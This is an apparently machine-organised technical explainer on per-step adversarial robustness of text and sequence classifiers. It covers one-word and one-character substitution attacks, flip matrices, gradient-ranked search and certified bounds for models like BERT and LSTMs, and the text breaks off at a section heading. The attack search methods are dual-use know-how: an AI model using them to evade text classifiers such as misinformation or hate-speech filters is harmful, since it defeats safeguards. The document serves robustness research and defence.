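# Per-step robustness of sequence models: measuring how hard it is to change a single input word or frame

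## What is measured, and why one step at a time

Per-step robustness measures how hard it is to change a machine-learning model's output by altering one position in its input. It applies to sequence models, which read their input as an ordered series of steps, such as the words of a review, short slices of a sound recording, or the pen strokes of a handwritten digit. Papers on the subject often call all of these "frames", including words. A step's robustness is the size of the smallest change to it that makes the model give a different answer while every other step stays the same.

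The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get them wrong. In a photograph, the alteration can affect every pixel and still be invisible because each pixel changes so little. In text, each word is either kept or replaced, and anyone with the original can count the replacements. The effect of a small change everywhere and the effect of a change in one place therefore need to be measured separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

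### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text model first looks up an embedding for each word, which is a vector (a list of numbers), often with 50 to 300 entries. Words used in similar ways tend to have nearby vectors, but La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* that such words don't always have similar meanings. "Good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts, so their vectors are close together in some widely used embeddings. A small change to a word's vector can therefore change the meaning a lot.

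Write an input of $T$ steps as $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, where $x_t$ is the vector at step $t$. A classifier computes a score $f_k(X)$ for every class $k$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Let $c$ stand for the answer on the unaltered input. The margin is the lead that $c$ holds over its best rival:

$$g(X) = f_c(X) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(X)$$

A sentiment classifier that scores a review 2.0 for "positive" and 0.8 for "negative" has a margin of 1.2. An altered input $X'$ causes a flip when $g(X')$ is zero or less, where $c$ is still the original answer. A tie counts as a flip by convention. For a model that writes text, the classes are the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its vocabulary, and the margin is the score of the most likely next token minus that of the second most likely.

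There are three common ways to measure the size of a change. Suppose the change to one vector is $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$. Its $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is 0.7. Its $\ell_2$ norm is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 0.5. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value, which is 0.4.

The same network can have very different radii depending on the norm. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied small transformers, networks in which each position draws on all the others. For a one-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, they proved that the model's answer stays the same under any change to a single word of up to 1.809 in $\ell_1$, 0.483 in $\ell_2$ or 0.043 in $\ell_\infty$, on average over the positions they tried. It makes no sense to compare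 radii in different norms, or radii from different embeddings that haven't been put on a common scale. La Malfa and colleagues put embeddings on a common scale by dividing each radius by the diameter of the embedding, the distance between the two words that lie farthest apart.

### Radii and profiles

The per-step radius at position $t$ is the size of the smallest change to $x_t$ alone that causes a flip:

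$$r_t(X) = \min \{\, \|\delta\|_p : g(x_1, \dots, x_t + \delta, \dots, x_T) \le 0 \,\}$$

Here $p$ is 1, 2 or $\infty$, depending on the norm. If no change to that step works, the radius is infinite. The list $(r_1, \dots, r_T)$ for one input is its per-step profile.

For the whole-input radius every step may move at once, each by up to the same amount $\varepsilon$. The radius is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some combination of moves causes a flip:

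$$r_{\text{all}}(X) = \min \{\, \varepsilon : g(x_1 + \delta_1, \dots, x_T + \delta_T) \le 0 \text{ for some } \delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \text{ with every } \|\delta_t\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Both are special cases of one definition. Shi and colleagues choose a set of positions that may change, let each one move by up to $\varepsilon$, and hold the rest fixed. A set with one position gives the per-step radius, and a set with all of them gives the whole-input radius. La Malfa and colleagues use a similar definition, called the "maximal safe radius", but they measure the change to the chosen words together, as one long vector, while Shi and colleagues limit each word separately. The two conventions agree under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but differ under the other $\ell_p$ norms. If each of $m$ steps may move by $\varepsilon$, the overall change can reach $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$, as Ko, Lyu and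 colleagues (2019) note in *POPQORN*. For sixteen steps and the $\ell_2$ norm, that is $4\varepsilon$.

The whole-input radius is never larger than the smallest per-step radius. Take the weakest step, $s$, and the smallest change to it that causes a flip, which has size $r_s$. Now make that change and leave all the other steps alone. A change of zero is within any allowance, so this is one of the combinations that count towards the whole-input radius at $\varepsilon = r_s$. A flip is already possible there, and so

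$$r_{\text{all}}(X) \le \min_t r_t(X)$$

All of this lets a vector move to any point in the embedding space, and most points in that space are not words. To measure edits that a person could type, restrict the moves to the vocabulary $V$. Writing $E(w)$ for the embedding of the word $w$,

$$r_t^{\text{word}}(X) = \min \{\, \|E(w) - x_t\|_p : w \in V,\ g(x_1, \dots, E(w), \dots, x_T) \le 0 \,\}$$

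Replacing a word also changes its vector, so $r_t \le r_t^{\text{word}}$. In the whole-input version, every word can be replaced by any word within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and the argument about the weakest step applies unchanged.

Many researchers count the words changed instead of measuring distance. *SAFER* (2020) gives each word a fixed list of synonyms and lets the attacker replace up to a given number of words with synonyms from their lists. Every one-word edit then has size one, so the profile reduces to a yes or no at each position, depending on whether any listed replacement causes a flip.

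For continuous changes to the vectors of a neural network, computing the exact radius is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers instead bound the radius from above and below. Any change known to cause a flip gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change below a certain size causes a flip gives a certified lower bound. For the one-layer Yelp model, Shi and colleagues proved an average lower bound of 0.483 in $\ell_2$ and found flipping replacement words at an average distance of 1.005, so the average per-step radius for those sentences lies between the two.

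Occasionally a lower bound proves that replacing a word with any other, grammatical or not, would leave the network's answer unchanged. This happens when the bound exceeds the diameter of the embedding, because no word in the vocabulary is then far enough away to cause a flip. La Malfa and colleagues report such words in some IMDB film reviews, for a small convolutional network with a low-dimensional embedding.

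### A model small enough to solve by hand

For a linear model no bounds are necessary, because every radius has an exact formula. Let the margin be

$$g(X) = b + w_1 \cdot x_1 + \dots + w_T \cdot x_T$$

where $w_t$ is a vector of weights for step $t$, and suppose that the margin on some input is 1.2. Adding $\delta$ to step $t$ changes the margin by $w_t \cdot \delta$. The most that a change of size $\varepsilon$ can take off is $\varepsilon \|w_t\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Under this rule $\ell_2$ pairs with itself and $\ell_\infty$ pairs with $\ell_1$. The $\ell_\infty$ case is easy to check: each entry of the vector may move by $\varepsilon$, the worst choice moves every entry in the harmful direction, and the loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Shi and colleagues use the same formula at the last stage of their proofs for transformers, where they apply it to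 linear functions that enclose the network.

The radii follow by division:

$$r_t = \frac{1.2}{\|w_t\|_q}, \qquad r_{\text{all}} = \frac{1.2}{\|w_1\|_q + \dots + \|w_T\|_q}$$

Here are two models with three steps each and the same margin of 1.2.

| | Weight norms | Per-step radii | Whole-input radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 0.267 |
| Model B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.267 |

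The models are equally robust by the whole-input radius, which is 0.267 for both. But a change of 0.5 to the first step can flip model A's prediction, while no change of that size to any single step flips model B's. The whole-input radius doesn't show that model A depends so heavily on its first step, or that its third step can move six times as far as the first before the prediction flips, which someone would need to know to repair the model.

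### The case for single steps

In 2019, Ko and colleagues produced the first certified bounds for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. They argued that the adversarial texts people fail to notice may well be those with the fewest changed words, so it is critical to know how hard it is to manipulate one word as opposed to all of them. Their derivation begins with changes spread evenly over every step, which they liken to noise in a camera, but they add that changes to part of the input are of more interest for language.

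In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether the number of changed words affects how readily readers notice edits. They recruited 378 adults and used more than 3,000 original and altered reviews, along with nine programs that attack a model by replacing words. Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer, compared with 21.43% of the originals. As more words were altered, participants grew more suspicious and the meaning became less clear. So far this supports Ko and colleagues.

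However, the study found that the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether participants still assigned the original sentiment to the text, or on the share of altered words they identified. The sentiment result makes sense because even a one-word edit can change what a review says. If "great" is replaced with "terrible", a model should change its answer. Changing fewer words makes an edit less suspicious on average, but the edit can still change the meaning. Evaluators should therefore check the replacement before treating a short radius at one word as a fault. The study also grouped its texts by the proportion of words altered, up to 40%, so it doesn't show results for one-word edits separately.

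A computer can also try every one-word replacement in a sentence. With 30 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 900,000. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) work with roughly these sizes in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. A dataset of 10,000 such sentences allows about nine billion replacements, which they consider too many for brute force, so they test the most promising ones first. Shi and colleagues got their upper bounds by trying the whole vocabulary at each position in a sentence and keeping the nearest word that caused a flip. This search gives the exact word-replacement radius and needs no access to the model's internals.

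Trying every edit becomes impractical when two positions may change. The same sentence has 435 pairs of positions, each with 900 million pairs of replacements, which comes to about 390 billion edits. Shi and colleagues give no upper bounds for two positions for this reason. Limiting replacements to synonym lists helps only so much, because the number of candidate sentences still grows exponentially with the number of words that may change. With ten alternatives for each of 30 words, there are 300 one-word edits and 43,500 edits of exactly two words. If every word may change, there are $11^{30}$ sentences, or about $1.7 \times 10^{31}$. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports that the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ possible variants and that the largest count is $10^{271}$.

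A one-step measurement also identifies particular words or frames to examine, which a whole-input radius cannot do. Ko and colleagues computed a bound for each word of a question that their network had classified as asking for a location, and "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest bounds. An engineer can use that result to judge whether the network's dependence on the word is sensible. Researchers have since applied one-position changes to large language models that users can only query. The method in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps one token for a near neighbour, samples answers before and after the swap, and compares the difference between the two batches with the ordinary variation among answers to the original prompt.

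### Changes at several steps

Most attack programs keep replacing words until the model's answer changes, although Xu and colleagues found that a good share of their successes need only one replacement. Because attackers aren't limited to one word, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) object in *RNN-Guard* that a model can be robust to every one-step change and still fail when several steps change together.

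Their theorem compares two sets of altered inputs for a fixed size $\varepsilon$. The one-step set contains every input that differs from the original at a single step, by at most $\varepsilon$. The all-step set contains every input in which each step changes by at most $\varepsilon$, possibly by zero. If there are two steps and each is a single number, the one-step set looks like a plus sign centred on the original, and the all-step set is the full square around it. The square contains the whole plus sign as well as points outside it, such as the square's corners.

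If no input in the square causes a flip, then no input on the plus sign does either, so robustness to all-step changes implies robustness to one-step changes, which is half of the theorem. The converse fails because an input elsewhere in the square can still cause a flip even when none on the plus sign does.

Zhang and colleagues stop there, leaving the remaining inputs uncertain. To complete the argument, we need a model that is robust to changes at one step but not to changes at all steps, and model A is an example. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, no change to a single step flips its prediction, because its smallest per-step radius is 0.4. But moving all three steps by 0.3 can reduce its margin of 1.2 by $0.3 \times 4.5 = 1.35$, which is enough to flip the prediction.

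How far apart can the two kinds of robustness be? In a linear model the profile fixes the whole-input radius, through

$$\frac{1}{r_{\text{all}}} = \frac{1}{r_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{r_T}$$

For model A the right-hand side is $2.5 + 0.833 + 0.417 = 3.75$, whose reciprocal is 0.267. Real networks are not linear, and no such formula exists for them. Take a model with two steps, each a single number, whose margin after changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ is $1 - \delta_1\delta_2$. Changing either step alone leaves the margin at 1 however large the change, so both per-step radii are infinite. Changing both steps by 1 brings the margin to zero, so the whole-input radius is 1, although someone who saw only the profile would think the model impossible to flip.

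Text that makes its point twice might behave a little like this. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of the film review "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre". Their search changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive by replacing "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", which changes both places where the reviewer is harsh.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well existing defences work when every step may change. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no change within a given size can flip the prediction. They trained small recurrent networks in several ways. Regular training has no defence. Adversarial training adds altered inputs found by a search procedure. POPQORN+ (an adaptation of Ko and colleagues' method) and Cert-RNN train the network so that proofs succeed, and Zhang and colleagues class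 both as defences against one-step changes. RNN-Guard trains for proofs against all-step changes. The table gives results on a set of film reviews, where every word's embedding may move by up to 0.03 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. "Survived" is the share of inputs whose prediction a standard gradient-based attack failed to flip. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what its internal state retains.

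| Training | Simple RNN: proved | Simple RNN: survived | LSTM: proved | LSTM: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.00% | 26.46% | 0.41% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 49.82% | 67.00% | 0.65% | 62.14% |
| POPQORN+ | 0.02% | 4.45% | 0.97% | 38.91% |
| Cert-RNN | 0.00% | 1.69% | 0.69% | 36.19% |
| RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 65.68% | 65.29% | 67.61% |

Across all the networks and datasets tested, certified accuracy never exceeded 5.52% for the two one-step defences and never fell below 63.85% for RNN-Guard. RNN-Guard does lower ordinary accuracy somewhat. On the film reviews it fell from 75.00% to 67.58% for the simple RNN and from 75.24% to 73.94% for the LSTM. On Yelp, an LSTM of the same size fell further, from 79.83% to 72.39%.

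An input may be robust even when the proof fails, so the near-zero entries under "proved" are only lower bounds on the share of robust inputs. For the LSTM with Cert-RNN training, proofs cover 0.69% of inputs and 36.19% survive the attack, so the true share could be anywhere between the two. A better proof method can raise the lower bound without any change to the network. In a separate comparison in the same work, an older method of enclosing the network's outputs certified 6.80% of inputs for one LSTM on the film reviews, and the method Zhang and colleagues devised certified 14.81% for the same LSTM.

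The "survived" columns are stronger evidence because they reflect predictions that the attack actually flipped. The simple RNN with Cert-RNN training withstood the attack on 1.69% of inputs, against 26.46% for the same kind of network with no defence. Training against one-step changes seems to have left it more fragile when all steps change. The results cover only changes to all steps; one-step certified accuracy for the same networks would show how much each loses in going from one step to all.

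Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which searches over many attack designs for one that suits the defence. They report that 61.37% of inputs survived it for the simple RNN with RNN-Guard training, at the same radius of 0.03. If the proof covering 65.29% of inputs is valid, at least that share should survive any attack at that radius, so the two tests presumably differ in some setting. This makes the second set of attack results harder to use than the first.

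They also wrongly describe Ko and colleagues' method as covering only one-step changes. Ko and colleagues published formulas that let every step move by $\varepsilon$, and they certify robustness to such changes in their first experiment, on images of handwritten digits. In their later experiments, on pen strokes and on questions, they chose to measure changes to one step while holding the others fixed.

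Changing every word's embedding vector by 0.03 need not produce any text that a person could type, and Zhang and colleagues leave the extension to actual word substitutions for later. The objection to all-step changes also applies to real substitutions. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) tests these on 200 inputs per dataset, allowing between one and four words to change. The share of inputs with a proof of robustness falls as the number of words rises. On SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, the language model BERT withstood every four-word substitution in only 6.42% of cases. It was more robust on long texts, withstanding every three-word substitution in 61.52% of cases on IMDB reviews.

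Certified radii shrink in the same way. For a news classifier with 50-dimensional embeddings, La Malfa and colleagues obtained average lower bounds of 0.04 when one word may change, 0.02 for two and 0.013 for three. The last two are close to one half and one third of the first, as the linear formula gives for equally weighted words with separate allowances. In Shi and colleagues' one-layer transformer for film-review sentences, the average falls from 0.454 for one position to 0.229 for two, but this comparison is rough because the sentences in the two-position test were shorter.

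Ko and colleagues' case for measuring single steps still holds if one uses the profile to diagnose weaknesses and not to guarantee robustness. A change to one step that flips the prediction is also among the changes allowed when every step can move, so an upper bound on any per-step radius is also an upper bound on the whole-input radius. A small radius at any step therefore means a small whole-input radius, but large radii at every step don't imply a large one. A certified lower bound for the whole input also holds for each step separately, though it can be far too cautious for most of them. For model A, the best possible whole-input certificate is 0.267, but the third step alone can move nine times as far without flipping the prediction.

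## Searching for the smallest change that works

One way to get upper bounds for a text classifier is to try every one-word replacement, as Shi and colleagues did. For a sentence of $L$ words and a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, this requires running the classifier $L \times |V|$ times.

Xu and colleagues ran this search on BERT with two datasets: AG News, whose articles fall into four topics and average 43 words, and MR, a set of positive and negative film reviews averaging 32 words. On one V100 graphics processor, the search took 720 seconds per article and 415 seconds per review, for totals of 197 and 115 hours. That works out to only about 1,000 texts from each dataset. At the same speed, searching all 120,000 articles in the AG News training set would take nearly three years.

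The alternative is to rank all $L \times |V|$ replacements with a fast estimate and run the classifier only on the most promising. This can miss some replacements that change the classifier's answer, but it yields no false positives because a replacement counts only if the classifier's actual answer changes.

### The flip matrix

Xu and colleagues record the results in a matrix with a row for each sentence that the classifier gets right and a column for each word in the vocabulary. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ has at least one word whose replacement by word $j$ changes the classifier's prediction, and 0 otherwise.

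With $N$ sentences, the flip capability of a word is the share of sentences that it can flip:

$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i A_{ij}$$

The robustness of the classifier is the share of sentence-word pairs that resist:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N|V|} \sum_{i,j} (1 - A_{ij})$$

Averaging each column and then averaging the results gives the average of the whole matrix, so the two measures are linked:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

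Here is a matrix for three sentences and a vocabulary of four words.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\kappa$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The average $\kappa$ is 1/4, so $\rho$ is 0.75. Yet someone who can choose the word can flip all three sentences. If the three flips were all in the first row, $\rho$ would still be 0.75, but no word would flip the other two sentences.

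### Estimating the matrix

Xu and colleagues use the gradient to fill in the matrix without trying every possibility. The gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's output changes as each entry of an input vector changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients to choose replacements earlier, in 2018.

The estimate starts by putting a placeholder at position $k$. BERT has a suitable one, the "mask" token that hides words during its training. Call the resulting sentence $s_k$, and let $P(y \mid s_k)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. The estimated log probability after word $w$ takes the placeholder's place is

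$$u_w^{(k)} = \log P(y \mid s_k) + \nabla \log P(y \mid s_k) \cdot \big(E(w) - E(\text{mask})\big)$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the placeholder's embedding. This is a first-order approximation: it follows the slope at the placeholder in a straight line until it reaches the new word.

Suppose embeddings have two entries and the placeholder is at $(0, 0)$. With the placeholder in the sentence, the log probability of the correct class is $-0.1$, or about 90%, and its gradient is $(-2, 1)$. For a word at $(0.5, -0.3)$, the estimated log probability is $-0.1 - 1.0 - 0.3 = -1.4$, or about 25%. In a two-class task, the prediction flips when the log probability falls below $-0.69$, or about 50%, so this word is worth testing.

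The classifier has to run forwards and backwards once for each of the $L$ positions. After that, each of the $L \times |V|$ estimates takes only one inner product. Testing then has two phases.

1. Sort all the replacements for the sentence by $u_w^{(k)}$, lowest first, and run the classifier on them in that order. Stop after $m$ failures in a row.
2. Sort the words by how many other sentences of the same class they have flipped so far. Test each word only at the position where its estimate is lowest, and again stop after $m$ failures in a row.

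The second phase catches words that the gradient ranks too low but that have worked elsewhere. With no limit on $m$, the procedure becomes an exhaustive search. Xu and colleagues normally set $m$ to 512, so a sentence for which no candidate works requires 1,024 tests in addition to the gradient runs. The average on the film reviews was 12,242 queries per sentence. An exhaustive search of a 32-word review takes about 640,000 queries, even after they cut the vocabulary from 30,000 entries to 20,000 by removing punctuation and word fragments.

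The procedure counts missed flips as resistance, so it gives a lower bound on each $\kappa$ and an upper bound on $\rho$. For BERT, it estimated $\rho$ at 91.5% on news (exact value 90.9%) and 86.4% on film reviews (exact value 83.8%). If the estimates and exact values refer to the same sample, the shortlist found about 93% of the flipping pairs for news and 84% for reviews. A simpler version takes the gradient at the original word instead of at a placeholder and needs only one pair of runs per sentence, but its estimate was further from the exact value for the same running time.

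### How often one word is enough

In the exhaustive search, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news articles and 12.4% of the film reviews. The top 0.1% of words could each flip at least 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews.

By the identity above, the average $\kappa$ is 9.1% for news and 16.2% for reviews, so nearly every word does at least two thirds as well as the average word. This is probably because many sentences depend on one word, and replacing it with any other word removes that evidence. That is more likely than almost all English words being strong evidence for the wrong topic. The matrix doesn't show whether a flip was caused by inserting the new word or removing the original.

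On AG News, "Linux" had a $\kappa$ of 49%, and seven of the ten strongest words had to do with technology. A report on a football match doesn't become technology news because it contains the word "Linux", so Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned a superficial association. When they deleted the ten strongest words from articles that already contained them, accuracy hardly fell. The classifier did not depend on these words, but gave them too much weight when they appeared in other articles. On film reviews, the strongest words were mostly negative ones such as "never", for which a change of answer is easier to justify.

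To find out how many sentences are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$ and tried them throughout each test sentence. They counted a success only if a separate model rated the new sentence as sufficiently similar to the original. One word was enough to change BERT's classification of 82.7% of the news articles and 93.5% of the film reviews that it had classified correctly. They also tested short film-review excerpts (SST-2), a hate-speech dataset, and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Across the eight combinations of dataset and model, the success rate was at least 73%, and it was above 80% in seven.

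Human raters judged 100 altered texts from each dataset, drawn from texts that two other attack programs had also flipped. They said the original label still applied in 87% of judgements for news and 93% for film reviews. For the other two programs, which may change several words, the figures were 80% and 82% on news and 69% and 83% on reviews. So most of the one-word flips look like real errors, though in the rest the replacement may have changed what the text says. Raters were most consistent about the label, where two raters gave the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with less than half the time on similarity.

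### Worst case or average

The same classifier can have a $\rho$ of 90.9% and a one-word success rate of 82.7% because an attacker needs only one word that flips the prediction. If 9.1% of sentence-word pairs flip and the vocabulary has 20,000 words, the average article has about 1,800 such words. If every sentence in a dataset had exactly one, an attacker could flip every sentence, yet $\rho$ would be 99.995%.

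Adding positions to the matrix shows how the measures relate. Let $F_{itj}$ be 1 if word $j$ at position $t$ flips sentence $i$. $\rho$ takes the worst case over positions and averages over words and sentences. The per-step profile, in its yes-or-no form, takes the worst case over words and keeps the positions separate. An attack success rate takes the worst case over both and averages only over sentences. Averaging over all three would give the chance that a random word at a random position causes a flip. That chance can't exceed $1 - \rho$, and for long sentences it could be far smaller.

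Against a deliberate attacker, the relevant number is the worst case over words and positions. Xu and colleagues defend $\rho$ because a success rate measures only whether a sentence can be flipped, while $\rho$ also reflects how many different words would flip it. This is a fair point when two classifiers both have success rates close to 100% and one is much easier to flip by accident. But $\rho$ shouldn't be reported alone, because readers will take "90.9% robust" to mean that most sentences are safe.

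The two measures can diverge widely when a model is retrained. Xu and colleagues trained BERT for another 20,000 batches, keeping each sentence's original label even when they altered the sentence. In half of each batch, they made the single-word replacement that a gradient estimate rated most damaging. The other half was a random mix of original sentences, sentences with a random replacement, and sentences with a word typical of another class. The table shows each measure, in per cent, before and after retraining.

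| | Accuracy | $\rho$, training sentences | $\rho$, test sentences | One-word success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 → 94.3 | 91.5 → 97.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| MR film reviews | 87.7 → 87.5 | 86.4 → 99.8 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| SST-2 excerpts | 80.6 → 79.3 | 74.7 → 90.0 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 72.6 → 96.6 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |

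The defence reduced accuracy only slightly and took 1.1 to 1.4 hours of training. In 20 of 24 comparisons, it also made the classifiers harder to flip using three programs that may change several words. But the gain on training sentences exaggerates the benefit. For the film reviews, $\rho$ rose by 13.4 points on training sentences and by only 5.9 on new ones, so some of the improvement is probably memorisation. Also, 99.8% is too high a target for a sentiment classifier, since some one-word replacements should change its answer.

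On news, test $\rho$ rose by four points and one-word success fell by 49 points. On SST-2, $\rho$ rose by nearly the same amount, but one-word success fell by only 13 points. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the two measures even gave opposite results on whether robustness improved. Training with purely random replacements raised its test $\rho$ from 72.7% to 78.1%, which indicates greater robustness, but it also raised the one-word success rate from 73.2% to 92.2%, which means that changing a single word fooled the classifier on more sentences.

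### Measuring the distance

The flip matrix records whether a replacement flips the prediction, but not how far the new word is from the old one. La Malfa and colleagues measure that distance, and the smallest distance they find for a replacement that flips the prediction is an upper bound on the maximal safe radius.

They look for replacements with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It builds a tree of choices and spends most of its effort on the branches that have done well so far. Each branch at the first level stands for changing one position, each branch below it adds a second position, and so on. At every branch the program samples replacements from among the words nearest to the original, runs the classifier on each, and notes how far its confidence falls. It then expands the branch $v$ with the highest value of

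$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(v')}{N(v)}}$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the branch's score for lowering the classifier's confidence, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N(v')$ is the number of visits to the branch above it. The first term favours branches that have worked, and the second favours branches that the program has rarely tried. La Malfa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and drew 1,000 samples per branch. A final filter removes replacements that don't fit the grammar. When only one word may change, the tree has a single level, so the method just samples replacements at each position.

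The search originally scored each branch by the average fall in confidence over its samples, but this average could hide one effective replacement among hundreds of harmless ones. Scoring by the largest fall, the worst case, worked slightly better.

The search covered 100 texts from each dataset, with small convolutional and LSTM networks. These results are for one widely used embedding, 50-dimensional GloVe. NEWS is a set of short news texts in seven classes.

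| | Longest text allowed | Texts with a one-word flip | Positions with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 100 words | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| AG News | 49 words | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| SST film-review excerpts | 25 words | 81.1% | 37.4% |
| NEWS | 14 words | 96.5% | 34.0% |

The two right-hand columns show the share of texts with at least one weak position and the average share of positions that are weak. Two in five IMDB reviews have a weak position, but only one position in twenty is weak. Weak positions are much more common in the datasets with short texts, where the decision may rest on very few words.

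Texts within a dataset vary even more. The network assigned one AG News article to science and technology with a confidence of 0.53, and the search found a word replacement that changed this prediction at 47 of 48 positions. In another article on the same topic, classified with a confidence of 0.86, the search found no such replacement at any of the 42 positions. In a sports article classified with a confidence of 0.75, it found one at 3 of 33 positions, and replacing "championship" with "wrestling" changed the prediction to world news.

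For SST with the GloVe embedding, the search found a flip at 37.4% of positions. The replacements there lay an average distance of 0.385 away, about 5% of the embedding's diameter of 7.07. La Malfa and colleagues report a much larger average upper bound, 0.646 of the diameter, because they entered the full diameter at the 62.6% of positions where the search found no flip. (Averaging 0.054 over 37.4% of positions and 1 over the rest gives 0.646.) The 0.646 could be misread as meaning that a word has to move most of the way across the embedding before the answer changes. A position with no known flip has no upper bound, and it's clearer to report the number of such positions than to average in a substitute value.

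### Counting words and characters

In *TextVerifier*, Sun and Ruan (2023) define the maximal safe radius as the smallest number of words that must be replaced with synonyms to change the model's answer. Their program first tries every one-word substitution, and if one changes the answer, the radius is one. If none does, the program adds substitutions one at a time until the answer changes, then restores each original word it can while keeping the answer changed. The number of words still replaced is an upper bound on the radius. The program then tries every two-word substitution and continues with larger numbers of words until the lower and upper bounds meet.

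For one Yelp review, the first round gave an upper bound of nine words, but the exact minimum was three. A search that builds up changes step by step can therefore end far from the minimum. In a test on BERT, two rounds determined the exact count for over 850 of nearly 900 sentences. After the first round, BERT's average upper bound was 1.57 words on the short MR reviews, 3.67 on AG News and 4.50 on IMDB. The best of six existing attack programs averaged 2.23, 5.96 and 4.87 on the same datasets. Each program's average covers only the texts it flipped, so the comparison is rough.

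More recently, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also found that most successful alterations replaced a single word. This was true of an older recurrent network, BERT, and RoBERTa, a more heavily trained version of BERT. Among successful alterations of one to three words, the recurrent network was the most vulnerable and RoBERTa the least. The order reversed at four or more words, as expected if the stronger models usually need more changes.

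Exhaustive search takes much less computation when the edits are single characters. A text of $n$ characters has $n$ places where an edit can replace or delete a character, and $n + 1$ gaps where it can insert one. With an alphabet of $|\Gamma|$ characters, there are at most $(2n + 1)(|\Gamma| + 1)$ one-character edits. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, shorten the search by first putting a test character, normally a space, in each place in turn. They then try the whole alphabet only in the places where the test character did the most damage, and repeat the procedure if one edit isn't enough. On SST-2, this search changed BERT's label for every sentence it had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits. On AG News, whose texts are longer, 98.51% of attempts succeeded, with an average of 3.68 edits.

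*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures how much a shortlist like this misses by comparing it with an exhaustive search on small convolutional classifiers. The exhaustive search tries every one-character edit, up to 33,742 per sentence on SST-2 and 85,686 on AG News. The table gives the share of test sentences that the classifier gets right without edits, and the share that it also gets right under every edit each search tries.

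| | No edits | Shortlist | Every edit | Seconds per sentence, shortlist and every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 7.32 and 29.12 |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 48.78% | 2.09 and 4.23 |
| IMDB | 60.60% | 46.87% | 46.73% | 16.24 and 261.99 |

The shortlist missed at most about one sentence in 700, which is good evidence that such searches come close to the true answer for single edits, at least on networks this small. The accuracies are a poor guide to how ordinary classifiers would do, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues restricted how much any edit could change these networks' outputs, which made the networks less accurate. Longer texts were more robust here too. On AG News, the texts that withstood every edit averaged 248 characters and the others 221.

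For large language models, the closest recent evidence comes from adding text rather than replacing words. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant material in front of benchmark questions and found that the overall accuracy of state-of-the-art models barely changed. However, even strings of meaningless made-up words markedly shifted the predictions on a small fraction of questions. Some right answers became wrong and some wrong answers became right, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Which questions were affected depended mostly on the model, so a list of fragile inputs for one model is of little use for predicting which inputs are fragile for another.

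## Proving that no smaller change works: recurrent networks

If a search fails to flip a prediction, a change that flips it may still exist. TextVerifier rules this out for lists of synonyms by trying every possibility, but an embedding vector or a speech frame can move by any amount in any direction, which leaves infinitely many points to try.

A certified lower bound rules out all smaller changes at once, without testing them individually. For each possible answer, a verifier calculates a range that must contain every score the network could produce when the input at one step changes by up to $\varepsilon$. If the lowest score in the current answer's range is higher than the highest score in every other answer's range, no change of that size can flip the answer. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so a proof can fail even when the input is robust.

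### A two-step network with exact radii

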